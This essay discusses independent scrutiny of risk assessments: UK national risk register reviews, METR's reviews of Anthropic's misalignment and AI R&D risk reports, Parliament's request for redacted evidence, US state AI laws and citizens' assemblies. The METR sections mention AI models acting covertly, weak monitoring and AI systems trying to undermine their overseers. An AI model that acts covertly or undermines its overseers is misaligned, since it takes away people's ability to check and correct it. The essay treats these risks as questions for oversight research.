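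In January 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind its 2019 risk assessment. The Academy's *Building resilience* describes the review and lists its 13 recommendations. The reviewers found several assumptions that officials may never have explained to the departments contributing to the assessment. One was that preparing for a reasonable worst case would also prepare the country for milder, more likely versions of the same risk. COVID-19 had just shown that this assumption could fail badly, since plans for a deadly influenza had not produced mass testing.

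Secrecy limited who could notice such problems. The Royal Academy of Engineering said that security restrictions sometimes cut threat analysts off from the people who would have to respond. It recommended reviewing the assessment's classification so that more critics could take part, involving outside experts at every stage, and formally recording and evaluating each change of method. It also wanted officials to consider several scenarios for each risk and give less weight to likelihood when setting priorities.

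Officials adopted many of the recommendations in the next assessment, including one that readers can see, the separation of chronic from acute risks. The most radical recommendation, to try plotting impact against preparedness instead of likelihood, took longer. The pilot that the government announced in 2025 sounds quite close to it.

A House of Lords committee held a broader inquiry into extreme risks and reported in December 2021. Hilton told it that departments might exaggerate or play down their own risks to influence how much priority they got, and that the Cabinet Office needed the power to challenge them. Hilton also suggested sending the whole assessment to an academic institute for a second opinion, as Switzerland does. Outsiders can find things that insiders miss. For example, Hilton thought the financial crisis described in the 2020 register was ten times less likely and 10,000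 times less damaging than the one in other government estimates.

The committee criticised the secrecy of the process and said officials should publish the assessment by default, unless doing so endangered national security. It also proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. The government instead appointed a head of resilience within the Cabinet Office and promised Parliament an annual statement on risk. The 2023 register contained much more of the classified assessment than earlier editions.

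In 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that scientific advisers had too little freedom to dissent, that advisory groups faced too little outside challenge, and that ministers did not question the advice hard enough. It recommended regular use of "red teams", outsiders who challenge a plan's assumptions, and an independent statutory body to assess the country's preparedness. In January 2025, the government accepted the need for more independent challenge but did not commit to creating that body.

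Critics in Britain can therefore now see more of the evidence, including the pandemic scenario in some detail, but officials can still ignore their objections.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies write their own risk assessments and have largely chosen who checks them. In an October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR examined the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, which contained more than the public one, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic removed nothing from the review. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but did not change any conclusions.

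METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion, but for different reasons. It relied on its alignment assessment and safeguards as well as on its models' limited ability to act covertly. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put much less trust in the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

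This disagreement is easy to miss because both sides used the same word. Good alignment training might keep a much more capable model safe, but limited capability stops being a reason for safety as models improve. If METR is right, the August rating is weak evidence about the next model.

Examples that Anthropic left out of the published report led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without seeing those examples, outsiders can't judge whether they justify METR's view.

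An earlier exchange is an example of a useful answer to a challenge. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, but METR found that the sample was too small to show much and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence that the model could not automate research in key fields. METR published its original review beside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the criticism had changed.

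METR has since gained much better access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The first results appeared in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

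Anthropic could still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and whether they depended on the redacted material. That is better than an undisclosed redaction, but a reader who doubts METR's interpretation has little to check it against, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

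### Parliament asks for the evidence

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted study. The company's head for Britain and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

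Byrne argues that commercial sensitivity justifies keeping material out of print but not keeping it from a committee that can read it in private. That seems right in principle, though every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Commons committees can demand documents, but they have little practical power to make a company based in California comply. As a result, the committee with the public mandate has not seen the evidence, and METR, which has seen it, cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

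Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some METR employees have strong social ties to AI company staff. METR disclosed both facts itself. An accountant with similar ties might have to give up an audit. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

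Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but its reviews still have value because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on points that would embarrass the company. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a fully independent evaluator would have difficulty, because companies rarely make standardised claims about loss of control that anyone could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine its overseers. Nobody has written rules for misalignment equivalent to the accounting rules that auditors use to check a bank's accounts. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgment, which is a reason to publish evidence even when a trusted evaluator has already seen it.

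### What state laws require

American states have begun to make some of this compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

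Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach of the publication duties. A resident who thinks a company's framework is reckless can complain but has no right to a reply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires developers to publish a framework, and they must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, a small amount for a company that has just raised $81 billion. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

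The value of an audit depends on what the auditor checks and who pays. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own framework will not check whether the framework allows too much risk. Financial auditing shows why payment is a concern. In 2000 the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Congress later restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and created a board to inspect auditors.

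### Cremer and Kemp's case for democratic deliberation

Audits and expert reviews mostly test whether an assessor's reasoning is sound, and they do not settle whose values the assessment should reflect. Cremer and Kemp criticised the field's definitions for building in a minority's vision of the future, and they also want to open its policy recommendations to democratic deliberation.

Advocates of wider participation in risk assessment give three main reasons. Everyone would suffer from a global catastrophe, so a small group should not decide alone which risks to run. Groups with varied backgrounds are also more likely to notice possibilities that like-minded specialists overlook. Finally, some proposed remedies are themselves dangerous. A worldwide surveillance system might stop a terrorist from building a pandemic virus, but it could also help a dictator stay in power forever.

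A citizens' assembly is one way to organise such deliberation. Organisers choose members by lottery so that they roughly resemble the population, and the members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the issue and vote. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended changes to the abortion law in 2017, and voters approved reform in a referendum the next year. In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate policy. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter" but immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened many others. Although the French assembly had evidence and a public platform, it could not require the government to act on its proposals.

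An assembly on existential risk could reasonably decide how much weight a national register should give to later generations, or how much danger from AI the public would accept in return for faster medical research. Geologists would still estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt. The school experiments suggest this division of labour, with experts describing the hazards and citizens ranking them. Heather Douglas's work on dioxins is a reason not to make the division too strict, because experts also make value judgments when they describe hazards. Assembly members would therefore need the right to challenge the summary sheets and call other witnesses.

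### Objections to democratic deliberation

Most people have little reason to study a disaster that may never happen, and voters seem to give politicians little credit for preventing one. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although preparedness saved far more money than it cost. A citizens' assembly solves this problem only for its members, by giving them time and, usually, payment. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that citizens who took no part have no good reason to defer blindly to a few people who have come to think differently from them. An assembly's conclusions may therefore be more useful as the start of a public debate than as a decision.

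Organised groups may also capture the process. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee studied comments on 40 American regulations and found in 2006 that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business wanted. Members chosen by lottery are harder to lobby than officials because nobody knows in advance who they will be, but a company or a movement can still try to influence the briefing papers. The danger is greater in a small field where AI companies employ many of the specialists and a few donors pay for much of the independent research. Small changes in the materials could matter a great deal. In one case, showing members of the public a list of rare events and their odds drastically lowered their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI. Having opposing groups approve the papers jointly would help, though somebody would still have to choose the groups.

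Secrecy is a limited obstacle for an assembly. Its members might have to avoid discussing the worst diseases in detail, as the teams in the 2022 tournament did, but they could decide how many deaths count as a catastrophe without those details. Secrecy is a greater obstacle when the dispute is about whether a safeguard works, as it was between METR and Anthropic. A small panel with security clearance could examine that evidence, but it would have to ask the public to trust it, as METR does now.

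Future people cannot challenge a risk assessment, although the ranking of an extinction risk can depend on whether their interests are counted. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner who speaks for future generations and can advise public bodies and review their decisions, but not overrule them. In Yahaba, a small town in northern Japan, researchers in 2015 asked some residents to discuss local policy as if they were living in 2060. These groups gave more priority to difficult, slow projects than groups speaking for the present did. Such role-play can make people think further ahead, but the participants, like expert panels, still have to guess what future people would want, and future people did not choose either group.
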